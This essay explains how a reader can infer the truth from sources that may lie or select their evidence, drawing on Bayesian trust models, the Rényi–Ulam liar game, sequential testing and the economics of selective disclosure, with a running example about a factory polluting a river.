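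*Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, an online essay, quotes in full an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes in which people who agree come to disagree because they differ about a source's honesty. A Mr N announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers all think he would certainly say so if it were true, but they disagree about whether he would also say it of a safe drug.

| Viewer | Belief that the drug is safe, before | Chance that Mr N would call a safe drug unsafe | Belief that the drug is safe, after |
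|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Mr B | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Mr C | 90% | 99% | 90% |

Mr A and Mr C started with the same opinion of the drug and finished 82 percentage points apart, though neither made a mistake. If a dishonest Mr N would call every drug unsafe, both should now trust him less, because he said something they thought unlikely. Mr A's confidence that Mr N is honest falls from 99% to 91%, and Mr C's falls from 1% to 0.1%.

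The essay also takes an example from Jaynes, an experiment on extrasensory perception in which a subject guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100. Random guessing would get 7,420 right, give or take 77. The difference is too large to be luck, but it could come from telepathy or from a faulty or faked experiment. Someone who began by giving telepathy a 2% chance and a bad experiment 0.5% should now give telepathy an 80% chance. Someone who began by giving telepathy one chance in a million and a bad experiment 10% should now be nearly certain that the experiment was bad. A more impressive result would have changed neither conclusion, because both explanations predict impressive results.

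Judging sources by one's beliefs is dangerous because those beliefs may have come from the same sources. Erik Olsson's model of trust, the other main one that Merdes and colleagues examine, illustrates this. In it, a reader considers a range of possible reliabilities for each source, including those of habitual liars. With each report, she uses her average trust in the source to update her belief, and uses her current belief to update her trust. But the model treats each report as independent of the last, even when both come from the same person.

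Suppose she starts out 50% confident that the factory is guilty and has never heard of the author. She thinks his reliability r could be anything from 0 to 1, with higher values more probable (a density of 2r), so she expects him to be right two thirds of the time. He accuses the factory repeatedly.

| Accusations in a row | Odds of guilt, belief and trust treated together | Odds of guilt, Olsson's step-by-step rule |
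|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| 5 | 6 to 1 | 107 to 1 |

The middle column comes from a full Bayesian calculation, which keeps track of the possibility that all five accusations come from one bad source. Under the step-by-step rule, the first accusation makes guilt more likely, the second makes the author look reliable because it agrees, and that makes the third more persuasive. She ends up 99% sure of guilt, even though all five accusations came from the same stranger.

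Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested such rules in simulations where the true answer was known. According to von Sydow and colleagues, each simulated reader started with 66% trust in the source and received ten pieces of evidence. When the source was usually right, readers who revised their trust ended with slightly less accurate beliefs than those who never did. When the source was usually wrong, the readers who revised their trust failed to discover this, although the model allowed for it. Revising trust worked somewhat better when readers started with accurate background knowledge, but large errors remained in much of the range.

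Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated groups of 50 people who could talk to each other. When evidence was right 66% of the time, groups that revised their trust moved toward the truth faster at first, but groups with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, a trust-revising group split permanently into two camps. Each camp had come to regard the other as reliably wrong, so hearing the other side's arguments made its members more confident in their own view. The rule for revising trust produced this split even though the simulated people had no motive to deceive themselves.

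Judging a source by one's present belief is sound when that belief rests on evidence the source didn't supply. The belief then serves as an imperfect check on the source. Suppose the reader is 95% sure the factory is guilty because she has tested the river mud herself. If the author whose honesty she puts at 4 to 1 accuses the factory, the odds that he is honest should be multiplied by about 2.1, almost as much as the 7/3 from a claim she could check with certainty. If she were only 60% sure, the multiplier should be 1.2, and at 50% the accusation should have no effect. These figures assume that her confidence is well calibrated. If she is 95% sure of something false, the same rule will lead her to trust liars and dismiss honest authors. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, similarly concludes from simulations that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable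 conditions but can help when background knowledge is accurate enough.

### What a lie reveals

A reader can learn from a source she knows is lying if she knows what it wants. Suppose the company reports that it released 40 kilograms of waste. It wants the figure to look small, so she can take 40 as a minimum. If larger understatements are riskier, the true figure is probably not a thousand times greater. If she also knows from later audits that similar companies reported about half of what they released, her best estimate is 80 kilograms.

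Oey and Vul (2022), in *Inferring truth from lies*, tested whether people reason this way. In their game, one player draws 100 red and blue marbles, changes the colour of as many as he likes, and tells the other player how many are red. The other player, the judge, knows whether the first wants the guess to be too high or too low, and guesses how many were red originally. In one version, each change of colour took one click. In the other, the first change took one click, the second two, the third three, and so on, which made big lies tedious.

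The researchers analysed data from 131 students, who played against a computer. Judges whose opponent wanted a high guess lowered the reported number by about 7 marbles on average, and those whose opponent wanted a low guess raised it by about 6. They corrected by about 4 marbles more when lying was easy. This would have been reasonable against a human opponent, but the computer's lies averaged 5 marbles whether or not lying was easy. Judges received no direct feedback on individual guesses, so they had to rely on their idea of how a liar would behave. Those who told bigger lies themselves tended to make bigger corrections.

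A liar's statements can harm even someone who knows exactly how often he is right, if she is wrong about how he behaves. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020) simulated a player who tries to work out which of eleven coins a magician is tossing. The coins' chances of landing heads range from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Before each toss the magician predicts the result, and the player uses his accuracy so far to interpret the prediction.

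Outright lies did little harm. If the coin always lands heads and the magician always predicts tails, the player soon learns to reverse his predictions. Lies did the most harm when they often turned out true, as when the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time and he predicts tails. The researchers also varied how often the magician lied, from never to always. Across all coins and rates of lying, when he lied by naming the less likely side, the player failed to give the true coin even a 50% probability within 500 tosses in 19% of cases. A player who ignored him always passed 50%. When a player who listened did reach 99% on the true coin, she took about 150 tosses on average, compared with about 260 for a player who ignored him.

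Trpin and colleagues conclude that partial lies do more damage than outright ones in the long run. But their player mistakenly treats every prediction as new evidence. With the 70% coin, the magician always predicts tails, so his predictions carry no new information after the first few. Her score for him settles near 30%, which is accurate, so she takes each "tails" as a hint that the coin favours heads. By the formula in the paper, each prediction then moves her about 0.1 bits from the 70% coin toward the 80% coin, while watching the toss moves her back only 0.04 bits. She eventually becomes almost certain of the wrong coin. If she had allowed for a magician who always says the same thing, she could have safely ignored him.

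### What disagreement reveals

A more disputed inference starts from persistent disagreement. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior, and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end, their probabilities must be equal. Suppose two people think a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both return to 1/2.

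Everyday disagreements often end this way. If one person expects a bus in twenty minutes and another has just read on the timetable that it comes in six, they agree almost at once. But disputes like the one about the river last for decades, and each side can predict that the other won't change its mind. Some people infer that at least one side must then be behaving as if it had an aim other than the truth. This needn't involve conscious lying, since an unconscious bias would have the same effect.

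The inference is too strong, because honest people can distrust each other by mistake. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* gives an example with two honest, rational people. Each consults a private instrument that is right 99% of the time about a coin toss, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is irrational and would insist on the opposite answer whatever the evidence. One instrument gives the wrong answer, so one person reports 99% for heads and the other 99% for tails. Each should now raise the probability that she is wrong from 1% to only about 5%, and the probability that the other is irrational from 20% to about 93%.

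People may also start from different priors, as Jaynes's viewers did about Mr N, and Aumann's theorem doesn't apply when they do. So how strongly lasting disagreement suggests dishonesty depends on how often honest people fail to agree. If half of all honest pairs would still disagree about a question this hard, then lasting disagreement can at most double the odds that someone is not seeking the truth, even if every dishonest pair would disagree forever.

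The two retired chemists have disagreed for years about whether the factory harmed the river. One of them must be wrong, and their stubbornness is some evidence that at least one of them cares about something besides the truth. But this argument applies equally to both, so it gives the reader no reason to prefer either account.

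## Asking questions in sequence

So far the reader has taken whatever reports reached her. If one of the retired chemists agrees to an interview, she can choose what he reports on and use each answer to decide what to ask next. This is *adaptive questioning*, and it lets her learn the truth from some liars even when no list of questions written in advance would reveal it.

### Twenty questions with a liar

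Mathematicians study the problem as a parlour game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Pelc (2002), in *Searching games with errors*, traces the version with false answers, now called the *Rényi–Ulam game*, to Alfréd Rényi, who described it in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam, who included a similar one in his 1976 autobiography. In Ulam's version, one player thinks of a number between one and a million. Without lies, twenty questions are enough, because each one can halve the numbers that remain. Ulam asked how many the questioner would need if the other player could lie once or twice.

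A counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an object when one answer may be a lie. Suppose the questioner asks q questions. For each object, the answerer could give q + 1 different sequences of answers, one entirely truthful and the others with a lie in one of the q places. If two objects could produce the same sequence, the questioner couldn't tell them apart, so the number of objects times q + 1 can't exceed 2^q, the number of possible sequences. For a million objects this rules out 24 questions, and Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 are enough. That is five more than the 20 needed when every answer is truthful. Spencer (2003), in *LIAR!*, suggests trying the game with 100 objects, ten questions and one lie. The liar can just win, since 100 × 11 is 1,100 and there are only 1,024 sequences.

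The liar doesn't have to choose an object at the start. As *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) points out, he only has to make sure that some object still fits all but one of his answers. This is like an interviewee making up his story as he goes along.

If the answerer could lie without limit, the questioner could learn nothing from his answers, so every version of the game restricts his lying in some way. He has more chances to lie in a long interview than in a short one, so limiting his lies to a fraction r of his answers is more realistic than limiting them to a fixed number.

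### Three limits on lying

Spencer and Winkler worked out how large r can be before the questioner loses. She wins only if she can always identify the object with certainty. In Spencer and Winkler (1992), *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, the answer depends on the rules:

| Rule | She can win if r is below |
|---|---|
| He sees all her questions before answering any | 1/4 |
| She chooses each question after hearing the last answer | 1/3 |
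| She does the same, and at every earlier point his lies must also have stayed within a fraction r of his answers | 1/2 |

Below each threshold, the number of questions she needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of objects. Above it, she can't win with any number of questions unless there are very few objects.

The 1/4 limit applies to a written questionnaire, where the witness can read every question before choosing where to lie. Suppose two objects have different true answers to some of her questions. If he answers half of those questions as if the first object were right and half as if the second were, each object implies the same number of lies and she can't choose between them. With many objects, some pair must have different answers on no more than about half of her list, because no single question can separate more than about half of all pairs. He then needs to lie in only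 about a quarter of his answers.

In an interview, once a few candidates remain, she can use every later question to separate them, which raises the limit on the share of false answers to 1/3. But the liar still decides when to lie. Aslam and Dhagat point out in *Searching in the Presence of Linearly Bounded Errors* that a run of correct answers followed by a burst of false ones would be unlikely if errors were random, but a malicious answerer can produce it on purpose. If he may lie in 30 of 100 answers, he can tell the truth 70 times and then lie 30 times.

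The 1/2 limit would fit a case where a judge can check each of a witness's answers immediately and will dismiss him as soon as the share of lies so far exceeds r. If r is 0.4, the witness's first two answers must be true, because one lie in two would already be too many. He can save up lies for later only by telling the truth in the meantime.

The factory's guilt has only two possible answers, so the reader could simply ask about it again and again. If fewer than half of the answers can be lies, the majority will be right under any of the three rules. But a real liar will probably give the same false answer each time. Pelc studied a version of the game that forbids repeated questions, because repeating one would only bring back the same error. With M possible answers, she can then cope with e lies only if

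e < 2^(M − 3)

With two or three possible answers, even one lie can keep her from finding the right one. If she asks which of five causes killed the fish (the factory, a farm, an old mine, heat or disease), she can ask 15 different questions, such as whether it was either the factory or the farm. She can then find the cause even if he lies three times. A broader question gives her more ways to cross-check his answers.

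### Searching by halves

*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) describes a simple strategy that works for any r below 1/3. Suppose a former worker knows when somebody opened a valve at the factory. It happened during the two years before the fish died, a period of about a million (2²⁰) minutes. The reader wants to know the exact minute so that she can find out who was on duty.

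Suppose he has told her that it happened in the first year. She asks whether it was between January and June. If he says yes, she makes those months her current interval and asks about their first half. If he says no, she asks whether it was between July and December, and if he says yes to that, those months become her current interval.

If he says no to both, he has placed the event in the first year but in neither half of it, so at least one of the three answers must be a lie. She doesn't know which, so she discards all three and goes back to the interval she had before. She still counts any answer about that interval that she hasn't discarded. If she forgot it and asked again, a single lie could use up four of her questions instead of three.

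Once she has narrowed the time to a single minute, she uses her remaining questions to ask him to confirm it. If he denies it, she discards the denial and one of his confirmations, since one of the two must be false.

To see how many questions she needs, let Q be the total, T the number of answers she still trusts at the end, and d the number of groups she has discarded. Each trusted answer used up at most two questions and each discarded group at most three. Ignoring at most one leftover answer,

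Q ≤ 2T + 3d

Every discarded group contains a lie, so d can't exceed rQ. Therefore

T ≥ Q(1 − 3r)/2

She needs log₂(N) trusted answers to narrow N possibilities down to one, which takes about

Q = 2·log₂(N) / (1 − 3r)

questions. The final minute must then be the right one. If it were wrong, every confirmation of it would be a lie, and these lies together with those in the discarded groups would exceed his limit.

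For 2²⁰ minutes, she needs about 40 questions if he never lies, 100 if he may lie in 20% of his answers, and 400 if he may lie in 30%. One lie can waste three questions, so a witness who lies a third of the time can waste all of them. No other strategy works at that rate or above, but some use fewer questions. Even without lies, this one takes up to 40 when 20 would be enough.

### What she gains by adapting

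The game is equivalent to sending a message over an unreliable line while the receiver reports back what has arrived. The witness's answers are the message, and the questioner's next question depends on what she has received. Ruzomberka, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback*, give the best possible rate for this problem, which Elwyn Berlekamp and Kamil Zigangirov had worked out earlier. If r is below about 19%, and N is very large, the fastest strategy takes about

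log₂(N) / (1 − H(r)), where H(r) = −r·log₂(r) − (1 − r)·log₂(1 − r)

Above 19%, the rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 1/3. The table applies these formulas to 2²⁰ possibilities. Its last column, based on a result Rényi proved in 1961, gives the number of questions she would need if the same share of answers were wrong at random.

| False answers | Interval strategy | Fastest strategy | Random errors |
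|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 100 | 72 | 72 |
| 30% | 400 | 288 | 168 |
| One third | No number is enough | No number is enough | 245 |

When 20% of the answers are false, a questioner needs hardly any more questions with a liar who picks the worst moments to lie than with a careless witness who errs at random. At 30% she needs 120 more, and at one third she cannot find the truth from the liar at all. The comparison slightly favours the careless witness, because his random errors always leave a small chance that her conclusion is wrong, whereas she can be certain of any conclusion she reaches with the liar.

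When errors are random, a reasoner doesn't improve her long-run rate of learning by adapting her questions to earlier answers. Shannon proved this in 1956, and Rényi's figures assume that she picks her questions at random. So in the long run, the main reason to adapt is that somebody may be choosing which answers to falsify.

She can ask her questions in batches and adapt only between them. Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang (2022), in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback*, prove that for any r below 1/3 a fixed number of batches is enough, however many objects there are. She needs more batches as r approaches 1/3, and more questions in total than the fastest strategy requires, but a few batches could still achieve much of what asking one question at a time would.

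If the liar can lie only a fixed number of times, adapting matters even less. *The Asymptotic (Half) Liar Formula* (Whitty) gives seven questions, all written in advance, that identify one of 16 objects despite one lie. The counting argument shows that no adaptive strategy could do it in six. *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel* (Dumitriu and Spencer, 2005) shows that for larger games with a fixed number of lies, asking the questions in two batches works almost as well as using any number of batches.

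A witness who refuses to answer is much less of a problem than one who lies, because the questioner knows which answers are missing. Gupta and colleagues note that a questioner who writes all her questions in advance can cope with refusals to almost half of them. If she instead chooses each question in light of the earlier answers, she can cope with any share of refusals below 100%.

The kind of question matters too. Suppose she writes the minute as a 20-digit binary number and asks about one digit at a time. The liar can then use all his lies on one digit. Dhagat and colleagues prove a formula which implies that, if he may lie in 20% of his answers, she can't be sure of winning with such questions when there are more than 16 objects, even if she adapts her questions to his answers and asks as many as she likes. An interviewer has the same problem if she asks separately about the date, the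 weather and the name of the foreman. A worker who wants to protect the foreman can lie about the name and tell the truth about the rest. If she instead asks whether the foreman was there on the day of the storm, a lie about him may conflict with the worker's other answers.

### When to stop

On a question with two answers, the reader can also save effort by deciding after each report whether to collect another. In the standard method, which Wald (1945) developed in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, she collects reports until the odds pass a limit she set at the start. The method assumes that the reports are independent and that she knows how reliable they are.

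She first chooses two error rates. Let α be the chance she will accept of calling an innocent factory guilty, and β the chance of calling a guilty factory innocent. She multiplies the likelihood ratios of the reports as they arrive. If the product reaches A, she stops and calls the factory guilty. If it falls to B, she stops and calls it innocent. The limits are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

The formula for A follows from the definition of a likelihood ratio. Every series of reports that ends in a guilty verdict is at least A times as probable if the factory is guilty as if it is innocent. The same is true of their total probability, so 1 − β is at least A times α. A similar argument gives B. The actual error rates differ slightly from the chosen ones, because the last report usually takes the product a little past the limit.

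If she sets both error rates at 1%, the limits are odds of 99 to 1 either way. With reports that are right 70% of the time, she stops when either accusations or denials lead by six. This takes about 15 reports on average and gives the wrong verdict 0.6% of the time. If she had fixed the number of reports beforehand and gone with the majority, she would have needed 31 to keep the error rate below 1%.

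She needs fewer reports with a sequential test because the evidence is often one-sided from the beginning. About one time in eight, the first six reports all agree and she can stop there. A fixed plan has to be long enough for the unlucky cases, so in the others she keeps reading after the answer is clear. A sequential test can run past the fixed plan's 31 reports, but Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer reports on average.

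The saving depends on how sure she wants to be. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, study an idealised case in which evidence arrives continuously. When the two error rates are equal, a sequential test saves 36% to 75% of the evidence on average. It saves 51% if she accepts a 5% chance of error and 58% if she accepts 1%. When the error rates differ, the saving can be close to zero if the less favourable answer is true.

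### When a deceiver controls the evidence

Wald's test can mislead a reasoner if somebody else chooses the order of the reports. Suppose the factory is innocent, and the town's lawyer has a hundred reports, of which 30 accuse it. If he hands her six accusations first, she will stop at odds of 161 to 1 for guilt. If she had read all hundred, the order wouldn't have mattered, and she would have found 70 denials. She can protect herself by drawing the reports at random from the whole pile.

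A single witness can exploit her in the same way by telling his lies early. If he may lie in 30 of 100 answers, six lies at the start are enough to end the inquiry. He couldn't do this if, at every point, lies could make up no more than 30% of his answers so far.

Someone who controls only when the evidence ends has much less power. Suppose the lawyer must pass on every report as it arrives but can stop whenever he likes. If the factory is innocent, the chance that accusations will ever lead by six is (3/7)⁶, or about 0.6%. He has a 43% chance of getting a lead of one, but that would raise her belief only from 50% to 70%, which would be the right belief for her to hold if his decision to stop depended only on reports she had also seen.

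He can still keep her from reaching a verdict by stopping the test before the odds pass either limit. Wald's error rates don't apply to a test that somebody interrupts. If he can look at later reports before deciding whether to stop, he is also selecting evidence, which the next section covers.

The test is safer when the deceiver can't hide or reorder the evidence. Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients, could lie about why they died but couldn't easily conceal the number of deaths. *Sequential probability ratio test*, an encyclopedia article, describes research by David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showing that using the test to monitor doctors could have helped identify Shipman long before anyone did.

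### From the game to an interview

The theorems about the game all assume a limit on how often the witness lies, but in real life nobody tells the reader what that limit is. Pelc remarks that it is hard to find practical examples of the game with deliberate lies, apart from an enemy interfering with communications in wartime. Most applications involve accidental errors, such as faulty medical tests, and people can measure how often those errors occur.

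She could choose a limit herself. *Rényi-Ulam Games and Online Computation with Imperfect Advice* (2023) takes this approach to computer programs that receive advice of unknown quality. The program sets a tolerance, the largest number of wrong bits it can handle. The reader could likewise say that the valve opened at a certain minute *if* the worker lied in no more than 20% of his answers. The interval strategy can show her that she set the tolerance too low. If she discards 25 contradictory groups in 100 questions, he must have given at least 25 false answers.

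But he could be lying even if he never contradicts himself. He could choose a date in the wrong year and answer every question as if that date were correct. She would then end up at the wrong minute without discarding anything. To do this, he would have to lie in at least half of his answers, which all three rules forbid. So limiting his lies amounts to assuming that he can't keep up a complete false story.

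Sometimes she has good reason to assume this. He may not know what the other workers have told her, or which of his claims she can check, so a long false story would be risky. If he is the only person who knows when the valve opened and has had years to rehearse, she has much less reason to assume it, and he may just repeat the same story in response to her 400 questions.

She may also settle for less than certainty. According to Pelc, if less than half of the answers are lies, she can always narrow the possibilities to a short list whose length doesn't depend on how many she started with. When the fraction of lies is between 1/3 and 1/2, the liar can stop her from finding the exact minute, but she can still reduce a million minutes to a handful. She might then be able to identify the right one from old shift records.

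The game also assumes that every question has a definite answer. The valve opened at a particular minute, but whether the factory's waste "killed" the fish may be less clear if a hot summer had already weakened them. An honest chemist might deny that the waste killed them and also deny that something else did. If his questioner treated these answers as a contradictory group, she would conclude that he had lied, when he only had trouble applying the word "killed".

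Finally, she has to notice the contradictions. In the interval strategy they are obvious, since anything that happens in a year must happen in one half of it. In an interview, a worker's account may conflict with the speed of the river in a way only a hydrologist would see. An opponent with a reason to look for such conflicts could point them out to her, which is part of the case for debate.

*How to corner liars*, an online essay, recommends letting a suspect revise his story as often as he likes. After each revision, the questioner presents another fact for the suspect to explain. The essay argues that a liar will eventually need a revision that contradicts an earlier one. Readers objected that innocent people also speculate when asked to explain incriminating facts, and that few lies have such a convenient flaw.

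Both objections seem right, and they make a contradiction weaker evidence of lying. In the game, a contradiction proves that he lied. Suppose instead that 60% of liars contradict themselves in a long interview, and that 30% of honest people do too, because they forget or guess. A contradiction would only double the odds that the witness is a liar. An interview without one would multiply those odds by 4/7, which is about 0.8 bits of evidence that he is honest.

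## True evidence selected to mislead

True statements never contradict one another, so an interviewer who listens for contradictions won't catch a source who misleads by choosing which truths to tell. The town's lawyer did this by publishing three of ten water samples. An example with a coin shows more clearly what a reader can and can't infer from such a source.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and a reader thinks these equally likely. An advocate wants her to believe that the coin favors heads. He tosses it ten times, gets three heads and seven tails, and tells her only about the three heads. If she treats those as the only tosses, she will put the odds at about 13 to 1 that the coin favors heads. If she knows that he tossed it ten times and reports every head and no tails, she can work out that the other seven were tails, which makes the odds about 30 to 1 that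 it favors tails.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, argues that a listener has to update on the fact that a speaker following a certain rule chose to say these words, as well as on what the words mean. His example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three tosses whatever they showed, the report favors the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If he reports all the heads and nothing else, it favors the other coin by 16 to 1. If he had decided to give this report only if all ten tosses made him more than 98% sure of the heads-biased coin, the listener should be more than 98% sure too.

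The same reasoning solves the Monty Hall problem. A game show has money behind one of three doors. The contestant picks the first door, and the host opens the second, which has nothing behind it. If he always opens an empty door that she didn't pick, the third door has a two in three chance of hiding the money. If he always opens the second door whatever is behind it, the chance is one in two. If he opens a door only when her first choice was right, the chance is zero, and she should keep the first door.

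### When the number of tosses is unknown

Usually nobody tells the reader how many tosses there were. Suppose the advocate reports every head but no tails, and the reader knows only that he tossed the coin either three times or ten. Her conclusion depends heavily on which number she thought more likely before he spoke.

| Her initial chance that he tossed it three times, not ten | Her belief in the heads-biased coin after hearing of three heads |
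|---|---|
| 100% | 93% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 0% | 3% |

If she has almost no idea how many times he tossed the coin, she may learn very little from the report. Suppose she thinks any number of tosses up to a thousand was equally likely. Hearing of either three heads or thirty should then lower her belief in the heads-biased coin from 50% to 30%. A tails-biased coin takes 3.3 tosses on average to produce one more head, compared with 1.4 for a heads-biased coin, so its count of heads stays at each number for longer. Either tally is therefore 7/3 times as likely to come from the tails-biased coin.

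So if she doesn't know how many times he tossed the coin, there can be a limit to what she learns, however many heads he reports. If she learned that he had tossed it exactly a hundred times, the limit would disappear, because he would have about 70 heads to report from one coin and about 30 from the other. In the river case, finding out how many samples the laboratory took may be more useful than getting another dozen from the lawyer.

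### Being wrong about the filter

Davis (2019) points out in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* that a Bayesian who knows a truthful reporter's rule for choosing what to report will never be misled by it, but one who is wrong about the rule can be misled very badly. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In ten thousand tosses it will land tails about a hundred times, which gives a reporter who mentions only tails a hundred true examples. If the listener thought the reporter was impartial, and the only alternative was a coin that lands tails 99% of the time, those examples would give her more than 660 bits of evidence for the wrong coin.

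If only a few people select their evidence, a reasoner can compare their reports with everyone else's. This doesn't work if everyone faces the same pressure to select. Davis describes a town where two parties, the Blues and the Greens, fight over every issue. The Greens are in charge and punish anyone who reports more than one fact that helps the Blues for every three that help the Greens. Of the nine facts that bear on some decision, three help the Blues, three help the Greens, and three help neither. Green partisans suppress the three blue facts. Honest residents can each mention one without being punished, but they choose different ones, so all three circulate, though only a third as often as the other facts.

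Davis scores the public discussion by its entropy, a measure of how evenly attention is spread over the facts. Full reporting scores 3.17 bits, the partisans 2.58, and the cautious honest residents 3.03. A commenter objected that this treats six facts with one side missing as equal to six facts drawn at random. That seems right, since the missing facts all point the same way and entropy doesn't measure that. The score probably understates the damage, and Davis warns readers to be sceptical of the model's assumptions. But the example shows how a whole town of truthful people can give a visitor a lopsided picture, and questioning more of them would only make her more confident in it.

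As a partial remedy, Davis proposes that people say openly how they select what to report. A chemist who says "I never write about the factory, because my brother works there" lets readers know not to draw any conclusion from his silence about it.

Filtering can even turn favourable evidence into unfavourable evidence. If an advocate had a year to prepare and offers only a weak argument, he probably couldn't find a strong one. *Biased information as anti-information* explains this effect with a statistical model of censored data.

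### Why silence should count against a speaker

Under some conditions, a speaker can't mislead by selecting evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a speaker with verifiable evidence will end up disclosing all of it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or withhold any of them, but he can't falsify them.

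Suppose the factory kept an accurate log of how much waste it released, and townspeople think any figure from 0 to 100 tonnes equally likely. The company can publish the log or say nothing. If people took silence to mean an average release of 50 tonnes, a company that had released less would look better by publishing. Only companies that had released more than 50 would then stay silent, so people should take silence to mean about 75. But then companies that had released less than 75 would publish too, which raises the estimate for silent companies to about 88, and so on. In the end, townspeople assume that a silent company released the full 100 tonnes, so any company that released less gains by publishing. Economists call this *unraveling*.

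This works only under several conditions, each of which can fail. The company must be unable to forge the log, and people must know that it has the log. Publishing must be free, with room for everything. People must also know what the company wants them to believe, and they must assume the worst when it stays silent.

People often don't know whether a source has any evidence to withhold. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces only good results, so buyers can't tell whether a silent seller got bad results or inconclusive ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the factory kept no log. The unraveling then stops partway. A company with a log publishes it if the figure is below about 69 tonnes and otherwise says nothing. People who hear nothing should estimate 69 tonnes, so they will underestimate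 a release of 100 tonnes even though they are reasoning correctly.

The speaker's aim may also be unclear. An essay in Phenomenal World describes someone who tosses a coin, looks at it and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." This could be a helpful hint, a trick or a double bluff. If the listener doesn't know what the speaker wants her to believe, she can't tell which evidence he would leave out.

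A source may also be unable to disclose everything. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman with a chart showing that one model of furnace costs less over its lifetime. He can't chart every model under every assumption about fuel prices, so the buyer learns little from the absence of other charts, though she knows that he chose this one.

### The best few of many

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, ran an experiment with 414 students to study what happens when a sender can show only a limited amount of evidence. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, each with a 50% chance, and then drew N lettered balls from it, putting each back before drawing the next. The sender could show up to K of these balls to a receiver, who had to estimate the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates,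 and receivers earned more for accurate ones. In a red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. In a yellow urn, the figures were 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%.

If the sender shows only the single best ball, the meaning of a letter changes completely with the number of balls drawn.

| Balls drawn | Odds for red after seeing an A | Odds for red after seeing a B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 5 to 4 |
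| 10 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 127 |
| 50 | 1.005 to 1 | 1 to about 50 billion |

If only one ball is drawn, a B is mildly favourable evidence. But if a B is the best of ten, it is strong evidence for yellow, because a red urn would almost certainly have supplied an A. An A becomes worthless as evidence as the pool grows, since either urn will supply one. Farina and colleagues prove that for any fixed K, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's estimate falls to zero as N increases.

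It need not fall steadily, though. When K is 3, their theory predicts a correlation of 0.69 with three balls, 0.84 with ten and 0.22 with fifty. A sender with ten balls from a red urn can show three A's 90% of the time, while a sender with ten from a yellow urn can do so only 7% of the time. With fifty balls, a sender with a yellow urn can show three A's 89% of the time. Selected evidence can therefore be more informative than the same amount of unselected evidence, as long as the pool isn't too large and the receiver knows its size.

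The students' behaviour broadly followed the theory. When senders could show every ball, they showed only about two thirds of what was allowed, so unraveling failed even in this simple setting. When they had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they nearly always showed as many as they could and picked good ones. Receivers grew more sceptical as the pool grew, but not enough. On average, they overestimated the chance of red by 5 to 12 percentage points. Their mistakes were about as large when evidence was missing as when it was selected, but selection did more harm overall because receivers met it far more often.

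Farina and colleagues also found a minority of senders who chose not to mislead. When the urn was red, they showed their best balls, but when it was yellow, they held back the A's that would have misled the receiver. Largely because of them, messages carried more information than the theory predicted. When senders showed one ball out of fifty, the theory predicted a correlation of 0.06. An ideal receiver could have achieved 0.38, and the actual receivers achieved 0.23. The senders were students playing for about $30, so their behavior is weak evidence that a company facing a lawsuit would show as much restraint.

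### Whether a reasoner can always work out the filter

The advice so far has been to reason about the speaker's rule. Abram Demski has argued that this can be impossible for any reasoner whose beliefs a computer could calculate, even when the speaker is honest and follows a simple rule. The argument concerns a listener who hears a long series of statements and who meets these conditions:

- She considers a rich range of speakers. For any list of statements that a computer program could print one after another, she gives some probability to the speaker's working through that list.
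- She believes the speaker is honest. If she thinks it more than 50% likely that he will eventually assert something, she must give the thing itself a probability above 50%.
- Her beliefs are minimally consistent, which means that the probabilities she gives to a statement and its denial never add up to more than 100%.

Now suppose the speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic in the order a simple program derives them from the usual axioms. The listener gave some probability at the start to his following this order, and his statements keep fitting it, so her belief that he is following it can rise above 50%. She then expects, with more than 50% probability, that he will eventually assert any given theorem. Because she thinks he is honest, she must give more than 50% to every theorem, including those he hasn't reached. By minimal consistency, she gives less than 50% to every statement the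 axioms refute.

Anyone who could calculate her probabilities could therefore sort the provable statements of arithmetic from the refutable ones by checking which she gives a probability above 50%. Logicians have proved that no computer program can do this, so no program can calculate the beliefs of a listener who meets all three conditions. The speaker is easy to predict, because a program can produce his next statement. The difficulty comes from having to connect what he will say with what is true.

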